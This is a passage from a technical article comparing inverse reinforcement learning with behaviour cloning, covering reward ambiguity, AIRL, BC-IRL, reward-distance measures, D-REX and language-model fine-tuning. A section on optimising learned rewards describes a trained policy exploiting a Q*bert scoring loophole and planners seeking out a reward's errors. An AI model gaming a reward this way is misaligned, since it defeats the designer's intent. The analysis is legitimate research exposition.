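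The added terms are a case of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$, called the potential. Here $\Phi$ is $-V$. The potential added to the return when the car arrives at a corner is subtracted when it leaves, so the return for a trip changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state.

For example, suppose a driver turns left at a fork on 80% of trips and right on 20%. Left leads to a riverside road and right to a ring road, and both roads then reach the destination. Without discounting, all three rewards in the table produce this policy.

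| Decision | Log-policy reward | Riverside reward | Reward with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −0.22 | 0 | 9.78 |
| Turn right | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Drive the riverside road | 0 | 1.39 | −10 |
| Drive the ring road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of the left-hand trip | −0.22 | 1.39 | −0.22 |
| Return of the right-hand trip | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |

The left-hand trip always has a total reward 1.39 higher than the right-hand one, as an 80/20 split requires. The individual entries can be misleading. The last reward appears to describe someone who loves turning left and hates the riverside, but it adds 10 for the turn and subtracts 10 on the next road, so the two cancel.

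A policy contains too few numbers to determine the reward. On a grid of 100 corners with four roads each, the reward has 400 entries, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the probabilities at each corner sum to 1. The other 100 are the values of the corners, which the policy does not determine.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) found a further ambiguity when the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose a turn works 90% of the time. A reward of 1 when it works and −9 when it fails averages zero, so it produces the same behaviour as no reward. Rewards in places that no trip can reach also cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. These limits hold even with unlimited data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result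 to continuous states and actions.

All the rewards lead to the same policy in the original environment, so someone who wants a policy only for that environment can use any of them. The choice matters once the environment changes. If resurfacing makes the turn work every time, its average reward rises from 0 to 1. If ice cuts the success rate to 50%, the average falls to −4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this kind, the average reward could take any value wherever the dynamics have changed.

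### Assumptions and data that narrow the family

One way to narrow the family is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, this rules out any reward for the turn itself, so being on the riverside road must be worth 1.39 more than being on the ring road.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which demonstrations determine a state-only reward, up to an added constant. For deterministic dynamics, two states are linked if some state leads directly to either one, depending on the action. The condition is that chains of these links connect all the states.

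A taxi's behaviour on a grid of streets may not be enough to identify its reward. If the corners are coloured black and white like a chessboard and the taxi drives one block at every step without stopping, each move takes it to the other colour, so its choices don't affect which colours it visits. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every black corner and subtracting 1.11 from every white one therefore leaves its behaviour unchanged. Letting the taxi wait at even one corner would remove this ambiguity.

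The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be false. On the 100-corner grid, a policy has 300 independent probabilities but a state-only reward has only 100 numbers, so most policies do not match any state-only reward exactly. A clone estimated from a finite log will rarely match one either, even if the driver's reward does depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to find the state values that make the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

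The other way is to observe the driver under different conditions, assuming the preferences stay the same. Let $x$ be the extra reward for turning left and $y$ the extra reward for the riverside road. In the original 80/20 split, the logarithm of the odds of turning left is $x + y = 1.39$. Suppose the city then rebuilds the junction so that left leads to the ring road and right to the riverside. The logarithm of the odds becomes $x - y$. If the driver now turns left on half the trips, $x - y = 0$, so $x$ and $y$ are both 0.69.

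Observing a driver with a second discount factor can also separate $x$ from $y$. The riverside comes one step after the turn, so a driver with a discount factor of $\gamma$ chooses according to $x + \gamma y$. If a driver with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 turns left on 67% of trips, $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1.39. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics or discount factors differ enough. If no single reward fits both sets, an assumption is wrong.

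In practice, the two conditions must differ enough to give a precise estimate. With 400 trips under each condition, rebuilding the junction would give the riverside preference a standard error of about 0.09. Comparing discount factors of 1 and 0.95 would give a standard error of about 3.5, which is too large to estimate a preference of 1.39.

A deadline can provide similar variety in a single environment. As the deadline approaches, the demonstrator plans over fewer steps, so it chooses differently at the same corner. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can determine a reward that stays constant over time, if the final reward is known and the available routes are varied enough. A clone that uses one policy for every time step would average out the changes.

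Another option is to ask people to compare trips. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited noisy comparisons between pieces of trips would determine the reward of every possible transition, if people's errors follow the assumed model exactly. Gleave and Toyer note that answering such questions takes more mental effort.

### Choosing a reward by least squares

Without extra data, an algorithm can still pick one member of the family by a fixed rule. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* does this in two steps. It first trains a clone $\hat\pi$ with log loss, plus an optional penalty. It then chooses the state function $f$ that minimises the average of

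$$\Big(\log\hat\pi(a\mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)f(s')\Big)^2$$

over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The expression inside the brackets is the chosen reward, so the rule picks the smallest reward, in the squared sense, that explains the clone.

In the example, this rule gives 0.14 each to turning left and to the riverside road, and −0.55 each to turning right and to the ring road. It divides the preference equally between the turn and the road after it. If the driver cares only about the river, the rule wrongly assigns half of the preference to the turn. The paper states that this step selects a representative reward and does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

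The benefit of a fixed target is that one can measure how quickly an estimate approaches it. Suppose the state consists of $d$ continuous variables and $\beta$ measures how smoothly the soft Q-function varies with them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with high probability the average squared error of the reward after $N$ recorded decisions is at most

$$\left(\frac{|A|\,\tau}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

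where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps before the recording forgets where it started. With $\beta = 2$, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data for two state variables and 11 times as much for ten. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the dependence on $N$ in general, even if it knows which function $f$ to use.

The proof bounds the error in the reward by the clone's error times a modest factor. Finding this reward therefore takes about as much data as cloning, if the dynamics and the demonstrator's long-run state frequencies are known.

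When they are unknown, the paper's algorithm estimates what it needs from a second, independent recording. The error bound then includes a term with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million at a discount factor of 0.99. The paper has no experiments to show how large the error would be in practice. Its error measure also weights states by how often the demonstrator visits them, so it guarantees little about states the demonstrator rarely or never visits.

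### One function for policy and reward

IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) learns a single soft Q-function instead of first cloning a policy and then learning a reward. The soft Bellman equations then give both the policy and the reward, which is $Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, so the algorithm needs no separate reward network. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* groups IQ-Learn with ValueDICE as a method with an implicit reward.

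If the Q-function only had to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, fitting it would be behaviour cloning, with the Q-values as the scores that the network turns into probabilities. Any constant could then be added to all the scores in a state without changing the policy, but the implied rewards would change. For example, adding 10 to both scores at the fork leaves the 80/20 split unchanged, but raises the implied reward for each turn by 10 and lowers the implied reward for any road into the fork by $10\gamma$.

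IQ-Learn avoids this by also penalising large implied rewards. The penalty links each state's scores to those of the next state, so the recorded transitions affect the result, unlike in cloning. In the two-road example, a very small squared penalty would give the least-squares reward again, with the preference divided equally between turn and road. IQ-Learn therefore computes a reward differently but leaves the same ambiguity.

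### A signal for getting back on the route

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (CSIL) makes no attempt to recover the demonstrator's true reward from within the family. It uses a reward for which the clone is already optimal, then improves the policy by further training. The reward is the log-ratio

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)},$$

where $p$ is a prior policy, usually uniform, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Take $\alpha = 1$ and four roads at each corner. If the clone gives the driver's usual road a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the usual road has a reward of 1.22 and the others −1.61. At a corner unlike any in the log, the clone should fall back on the prior, which makes every reward zero.

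Ordinary neural networks often don't fall back to the prior in this way. If a clone gave high probability to some road out of town, far from any data, the learner would earn reward for taking it. CSIL therefore uses a network designed to return to the prior as inputs move away from the demonstrations.

At corners in the log, the reward ranks the roads in the same order as the clone's probabilities, so it adds no information. It is useful at corners outside the log. Suppose the car strays to such a corner, where one road leads back to the usual route with ten decisions left and the other three lead away for good. The clone chooses among the four at random. But it averages a reward of 0.80 per decision on the usual route, so the road back yields a total reward of about 8, while the other three yield none.

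Whether the learner acts on this difference depends on the rest of its objective. With a KL penalty of equal weight for departing from the uniform prior, each decision on the route would incur an average penalty of 0.80, exactly cancelling the reward. The learner would again choose at random, as expected from the argument about the log-policy reward. Penalising departures from the clone instead would remove that penalty, and with a weight of 1 the learner would take the road back at least 99.9% of the time.

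The log-ratio changes the learner's goal from copying the driver to reaching places where it knows what the driver did. To get there, the learner also has to know where its actions lead. It can learn this from trial runs, other recorded trips or a dynamics model, but not from the clone.

The 2023 paper reports strong results on simulated control tasks, including some controlled from images. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* provides a demanding comparison with a clone. The researchers started with pi-0.5, a large robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and fine-tuned it by cloning on demonstrations of simulated manipulation tasks. They then froze pi-0.5 and trained a much smaller policy alongside it. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions.

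The combined policy matched or improved on pi-0.5 in all six tasks and succeeded at least 90% of the time in five. It also outperformed reinforcement learning baselines that received a penalty of 1 per step until the task was complete. One of these baselines started from the same small clone and used the same demonstrations, so comparing it with the combined policy comes close to testing the learned reward against a known one. On a real robot, the method fine-tuned pi-0.5 to complete a task with less than 30 minutes of interaction.

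The log-ratio made a poor reward when the small policy learned only corrections to pi-0.5. The researchers attribute this to the policy modelling pi-0.5's errors rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. A cloned reference in relative entropy IRL creates a similar problem.

These gains came from interaction and a success signal as well as the demonstrations. Each simulated run used about 500,000 steps of interaction, and the simulator's success signal ended the task for the learner. The learned reward replaced the step penalty, but the learner still received information about success that plain cloning never had.

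## Does a learned reward still work where a cloned policy fails?

In several simulated tests, policies trained on a learned reward handled a new layout, a damaged body or more distant goals better than cloned policies did. The form of the reward mattered, and in every test the learner could practise in the new setting. Learning a reward also adds a risk, because an algorithm that maximises an imperfect reward tends to exploit the reward's errors.

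### Separating the goal from the route

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) can learn a reward that is no more portable than a clone. In its simplest form, the discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator as

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a neural network. When the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so $f$ equals $\log\pi$, the log-policy reward.

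Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a restricted form:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ is a reward that depends only on the state, and $h$ absorbs the potential shaping. After training, the engineer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. The function $g$ is the true reward plus a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently linked.

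The driver who turns left onto the riverside road on 80% of trips might do so because of the river. In that case, in the restricted form, $g$ is 1.39 on the riverside road and 0 elsewhere, while $h$ is 1.39 on the riverside road, 0 on the ring road and 1.61 at the fork. If the city swaps the two roads, the log-policy reward is still higher for turning left, which now leads onto the ring road. A soft planner that uses $g$ turns right, towards the river, 80% of the time.

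Fu and colleagues also prove that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under all dynamics. But because $g$ depends only on the state, it can't represent a dislike of left turns themselves.

### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and it still produced an optimal policy after they replaced all transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did little better than random choice after the same change.

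The second test used a maze in which the learner had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the learner to take the old path, which was now blocked.

For the third test, the researchers trained on a simulated four-legged ant, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn the body and crawl with the hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy trained on the undamaged ant scored −59 and did not move forward.

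The GAIL policy was not retrained on the new body, so comparing it with the retrained policy does not isolate the benefit of the reward. AIRL with a state-action reward is a better control, because its policy was retrained and still failed to move forward, which shows that retraining was not enough without a suitable reward. However, none of these transfer tests included a policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning.

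Restricting the reward to depend only on state can also lower performance in the original environment. On an unchanged HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,839 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. Someone who doesn't expect the environment to change may therefore prefer the state-action reward, even though it is less portable.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a reward that depends on both state and action, and learns a separate potential function to account for shaping. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to policies that choose between longer-running options, but still describes learned rewards as generally "heavily entangled" with the dynamics.

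### Training a reward through the policy it produces

A change of goal or starting position is a different problem from a change of dynamics. The learner needs a reward that guides it through places the demonstrator never visited. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that maximum-entropy methods often fail to provide one.

With a flexible neural network, maximum-entropy IRL can give demonstrated trips higher returns than the learner's own by assigning high reward near the demonstrations and uniformly low reward everywhere else. That can be enough to reproduce the trips, but it doesn't show a learner that starts elsewhere which way to go.

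BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy that it produces. Its inner loop takes a reinforcement-learning step from policy parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'$, using the current reward $R_\psi$. Its outer loop measures the cloning loss of the updated policy and changes the reward parameters $\psi$ to reduce it:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta; R_\psi), \qquad \nabla_\psi L = \frac{\partial L(\theta')}{\partial\theta'}\,\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\psi}.$$

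Here $J$ is the policy's expected return under the learned reward, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is the squared error on the demonstrated actions. Suppose the driver steered at 10 degrees through a bend, and the inner loop moves the learner from 6 degrees to 7, which leaves a squared error of 9. If a slightly higher reward for staying near the centre of the lane would have moved the learner to 7.5 degrees, the error would have been 6.25, so the outer loop raises that reward.

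The cloning loss changes the policy only through the reward. The inner loop also uses the learner's own trips, so the reward in places the log doesn't cover affects how well the learner later matches the demonstrator.

Szot and colleagues first compared BC-IRL with AIRL on a task where a point had to move to the centre of a square. The four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions, forming an X. AIRL learned a high reward along the X and a low one elsewhere, while BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every side. After 5 million steps of training, new policies that started away from the demonstrations finished at an average squared distance from the goal of 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's.

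AIRL's average varied widely between runs, and it fell to 0.08 when practice increased to 15 million steps. Its reward was highest close to the goal but hard to learn from. A poor transfer result can therefore mean the learner needs more practice, not that the reward has the wrong goal.

The harder test used a simulated seven-joint robot arm. The researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations of reaching for goals in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, then tested it on goals from larger cubes. In the table, "policy" means they reused the trained policy unchanged, and "reward" means they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the test setting.

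| Side of test cube | Clone | GAIL policy | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | BC-IRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 86% | 88% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.40 m | 56% | 58% | 94% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.55 m | 35% | 37% | 34% | 48% | 76% |

Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the training cube. The AIRL reward transferred well to the middle cube but did no better than the clone on the largest one. BC-IRL's advantage on the largest cube came partly from its policy, which reached 48% of the goals without further training. A new policy trained on its reward reached 76%.

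This is good evidence that a learned reward can work where a clone fails, but the task is an easy one. Almost all that matters in reaching is the distance to the goal, and an engineer could write that reward by hand. BC-IRL also needs an inner loop that is differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out some of the more data-efficient reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Uchibe and Doya ran a related test on a physical robot arm. A motion-planning program supplied demonstrations from three starting poses, and the IRL learners could practise from those and two new ones. The clone did worst of the five methods compared, but again, unlike the clone, the IRL learners had experience of the new poses.

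### Comparing rewards without training a policy

When a transferred reward gives a poor policy, either the reward or the reinforcement learning may be at fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a way to compare rewards directly, called EPIC. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

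where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random states and actions. Any potential added to the original reward cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. As *STARC* (2023) explains, rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have a distance of 0. Rewards with a correlation of 0.9 have a distance of 0.22, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

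Because EPIC uses random states, on the grid it would need the reward for moving from one end of town to the other in a single step. The reward was learned without data on such a move, so its value for that move could be anything.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) changed the calculation to use next states from a model of the dynamics, and called the result the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD). The table compares the two measures on Reacher, the simulated-arm task. It shows the distance from the true reward for two learned reward networks, one trained on numerical reward labels and the other on comparisons between trips. Both measures use transitions from a random policy.

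| Learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC wrongly ranked the second reward as closer to the true reward, while DARD ranked the two correctly. The size of the DARD distance was less informative, because it rose by about a quarter while the return fell by 60%.

DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same, so a low distance in the old environment does not guarantee that a learned reward will work for a robot with two disabled legs. EPIC does not assume this, and in its original paper it predicted returns even in unseen environments. Both measures need the true reward for this kind of test, so they can only be used this way in simulators and other cases where that reward is already known.

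Wulfe and colleagues also note that small errors in the learned reward can dominate DARD's comparison when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

A transferred reward is useful only if it describes what the demonstrator wanted. Uchibe and Doya inferred rewards from seven people who tried to balance a long pole and a short one. The best performer's inferred reward was about the same for both poles. Another person balanced the long pole but did badly with the short one, and the method inferred different rewards for the two poles. Uchibe and Doya suggest that this person used different reward functions. It seems at least as likely that the person wanted the same thing both times but lacked the skill to achieve it with the short pole.

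An accurate clone that samples its actions makes mistakes about as often as the demonstrator does. If a driver misses an exit on 20% of trips, the clone also misses it on about 20%. A clone that always takes its most likely action would never miss the exit in this case, but if the driver missed it on 60% of trips, it would miss it every time.

Maximum-entropy IRL treats the less frequent choice as noise, so if the driver takes the exit on 80% of trips, an ordinary planner using the learned reward takes it every time. This corrects random lapses but not consistent errors. Suppose an old map leads the driver to take a slow road on 90% of trips. The learned reward is then 2.20 higher for the slow road than for the fast one, and the planner always takes the slow road.

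A better model of the driver's reasoning could correct this error. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and an inconsistent preference for immediate rewards, while inferring a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether an algorithm could instead learn both the biases and the preferences from behaviour alone.

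They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward, and the planner $p$ is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including any biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward, some planner makes the pair compatible, because $p$ can return $\pi$ for every input.

A driver who always takes the riverside road could therefore:

- like the river and plan well;
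- hate the river and choose the worst route every time;
- have no preferences and take the riverside road regardless.

Enough observations under different dynamics can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they may not remove this one, because each explanation can predict the driver's behaviour in every town. Whichever policy the learner follows, even a cautious one, some compatible reward makes its loss of return at least half the largest loss possible.

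The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't help. Any compatible pair can generate the policy with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three useless pairs need little more than the policy:

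- no reward, with a planner that always returns the observed policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises it.

The second of these is much like a cloned policy written as a reward. By this standard, the simplest account of someone's preferences can be that they wanted to do exactly what they did. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of a person's values from its opposite.

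The remaining step is that the sensible account is more complicated than the useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. The sensible account would need to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so it would need information that isn't in the behaviour. The result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible account a very short description.

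Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current IRL methods can perform well on well-specified problems, and that people often agree when they judge each other's motives. They argue that people agree because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make, and that an algorithm would need similar assumptions. One option they mention is to learn the planner from people whose rewards are known. For example, researchers could pay drivers to arrive quickly, record how they fall short, and use the same model of planning for drivers whose preferences are unknown. This works only if people make similar mistakes in both cases.

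### Ranking a clone against noisier versions of itself

Even a weak assumption about the demonstrator's competence can rule out some of these explanations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) assume that the demonstrator does better than random and that adding random actions to a clone makes it worse. A demonstrator who hated the river and always chose the worst route would violate these assumptions.

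Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations by maximum likelihood.
2. Run the clone with several levels of noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual action otherwise.
3. Train a neural-network reward to give higher returns to trips with less noise.
4. Train a new policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.

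The third step uses a cross-entropy loss on pairs of trips. If the reward gives the better trip a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the model's probability of the correct ranking is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Reversing the two totals would raise the loss to 2.13.

Suppose the clone passes 5 traffic lights without noise, 7 with a little and 9 with a lot. The learned reward then penalises lights, and the new policy may find a route the demonstrator never used, with only 3 lights. If the number of bridges is about the same at every noise level, the reward can give bridges no weight.

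Brown and colleagues note that methods such as relative entropy IRL resemble a special case of their own, with a single noise level and a linear reward, when they compare demonstrations with random trips. They also show that rankings contain information that demonstrations lack, because a reward can make the demonstrator's policy optimal and still give a slightly bad policy and a terrible one the same return. In theory, seven random comparisons that agree with the true reward are enough to remove 99% of the ambiguity in a linear reward. Comparisons between noise levels are not random, so this figure is only a guide.

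They also give a sufficient condition for the new policy to outperform the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible by more than

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in feature expectations between the new policy and the optimal one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the required shortfall, and an error of 0.1 adds 20. The method therefore has most to offer when the demonstrator is poor and the reward is accurate.

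The experiments used partly trained reinforcement-learning agents as demonstrators, with one recorded run for each MuJoCo task and ten for each Atari game. The table gives average scores, with the best demonstration's score in brackets.

| Task | Demonstrations | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 (1,168) | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 (188) | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 (2,216) | 1,269 | 7,220 |
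| Breakout | 35 (59) | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 86 (134) | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 3.7 (14) | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 (850) | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 (720) | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 (930) | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. It also beat training on a constant reward of 1 per step in every game except Pong, so it usually learned more than how to survive. The scores are somewhat inflated because Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs, and choosing that run requires the true score. GAIL scored 2,700 in Hopper, higher than D-REX.

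The noise assumption held well in these tasks, where the clone's return fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may not hold in more complex domains. For instance, if a cloned driver circles the same block forever, an occasional random turn would help it escape, but D-REX would learn to assign escaping a lower reward.

### Optimising the errors in a reward

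Optimising a learned reward can produce a worse policy than cloning. In Pong, the clone scored 8.6, better than the average demonstration, while the policy trained on D-REX's reward scored −9.5. In Q*bert, the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This inflated the true score, so it counted as a success, but a designer who wanted the game played normally would probably not consider it one.

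A planner that maximises a learned reward tends to pick routes whose returns are overestimated, even when the errors are random. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good routes, and the learned return for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The route it picks will look about 3.2 better than average, and the entire difference will be error. If the true returns also vary, with the same standard deviation, the chosen route will look about 4.6 better than average, and half of that will be real, so the planner still gains from using the reward. But a single route with a true return of −3 and an error of +10 would score 7, and the planner would probably choose it.

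The argument for imitation is that a cloned policy, although it also makes errors, isn't trained to search for actions with unusually high scores. In states like those in the demonstrations, it mostly does what the demonstrator did. A better planner can make a flawed reward more dangerous, because it can find high-scoring behaviour that a weaker planner would miss. Penalising the new policy for departing from the clone reduces this danger, but also limits how far it can improve on the demonstrator.

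A clone is safe only while it stays near its data, and small mistakes or a changed environment can move it away. In Szot and colleagues' reaching task, the clone's success rate fell from 86% to 35% as the goals moved further from the demonstrations. Its training gives no reason to expect the other 65% of attempts to fail harmlessly. A clone also copies a flawed demonstrator's harmful mistakes in situations the data covers, where a good reward could correct them.

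Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards, like cloned policies, are unreliable outside their training data. A clone reaches unfamiliar states when it drifts or the environment changes. A policy trained on a learned reward may also move towards them because the reward is too high there. Practice in the new environment can teach this policy how to move, but it cannot correct the reward. On the most distant goals in the reaching task, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 34% of the time, about as often as the clone, which had no practice.

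## Does the comparison come out the same for language models?

In published tests, language models trained on a reward inferred from demonstrations have mostly outscored models cloned from the same demonstrations. Simulated robots show a similar result, but the explanation must differ, because an IRL learner that writes text has no map or simulator that the clone lacks. The leading explanation is that a model can often learn to recognise a good answer from less data than it needs to learn to write one.

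### Fine-tuning as cloning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is a complete answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the cross-entropy loss on the tokens of example answers, so it is behaviour cloning.

Text generation has perfectly predictable dynamics, unlike driving or controlling a robot arm, because choosing a token always appends it to the text. An IRL learner can therefore generate as many trial answers as its compute allows, but it learns nothing from them about how the environment behaves. In the control benchmarks, that knowledge accounted for much of its advantage over behaviour cloning.

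The argument about compounding errors is also weaker for language models. The log-loss guarantee doesn't get worse as answers get longer, provided some model in the class matches the demonstrator. Practice at recovering from mistakes also helps only if the learner can recover, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a language model cannot take back a token unless it is given a way to backtrack.

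Text prompts also have far more correct answers than most driving problems have correct actions. Suppose a demonstrator, when asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. A model that always writes "Paris" is never wrong, but its expected cross-entropy is infinite because it gives the longer answer a probability of zero. Cloning uses data to learn how often the demonstrator uses each phrasing, which most users don't care about.

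### A simple demonstrator or a simple reward

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. It treats a complete answer as a single action, which loses nothing when the transitions are known and deterministic. The learner sees $m$ questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator, and must answer new questions nearly as well as the demonstrator.

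The standard analysis of cloning assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$ that is not too large. If the demonstrator is optimal, then with probability $1-\delta$ the clone loses at most $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$ in average reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$ and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. Their assumption requires only a model of what makes a solution correct, while the standard one requires a model of how particular students write up their solutions.

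For optimal demonstrators, assuming a small class of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Any class of policies can be turned into a class of rewards that is no larger by counting an answer as correct if the policy might produce it. A small class of rewards doesn't imply a small class of policies, because many policies can be optimal for the same reward. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, there are $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, ways to choose which correct answers the demonstrator uses, even before choosing how often it gives each one.

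Maximising likelihood can then fail with only two candidate rewards. In the first construction, every question has two answers, 0 and 1. The true reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both, so the demonstrator always answers 0. The cloner searches over every policy that is optimal for either reward. A policy that answers 0 to the questions in the data and 1 to all others has the same likelihood as one that always answers 0. If new questions almost never repeat old ones, the clone can be wrong almost every time, however much data it has.

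That failure depends on an unlucky choice between equally likely policies. A second construction removes the tie by allowing each reward only one policy, which picks uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. Suppose the true reward accepts 101 answers to a single question and the false reward accepts 100, with one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives the common answer, the policy for the false reward assigns it a probability of 1/100, and the policy for the true reward assigns it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore always selects the false reward, and the clone is right on 1% of attempts.

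### A learner that hedges between rewards

The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every candidate reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a demonstrator who is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every reward that accepts it.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of any reward that rejects it to zero.
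4. Double the weight of any remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right, but step 4 still works because the true reward always accepts the demonstration. The true reward's weight therefore never falls to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. The learner picks the answer with the most support, so the weight it doubles in step 4 is at most the weight it removes in step 3, and the total weight cannot rise. After $M$ mistakes the true reward has a weight of $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,024 candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the rewards that still fit the data can make 511 in the worst case.

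Both constructions become easy for this learner. It chooses the answer that both rewards accept, which is correct whichever reward is true.

To answer new questions, the learner picks at random one of the policies it used during training. A version with gentler updates loses at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

in average reward when the demonstrations are optimal. With 1,000 candidate rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, that is 1.5%. The cloning bound with 1,000 candidate policies is 0.6%, so the two are comparable in size and differ in what they assume. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward by $\Delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$. The number of possible answers appears nowhere.

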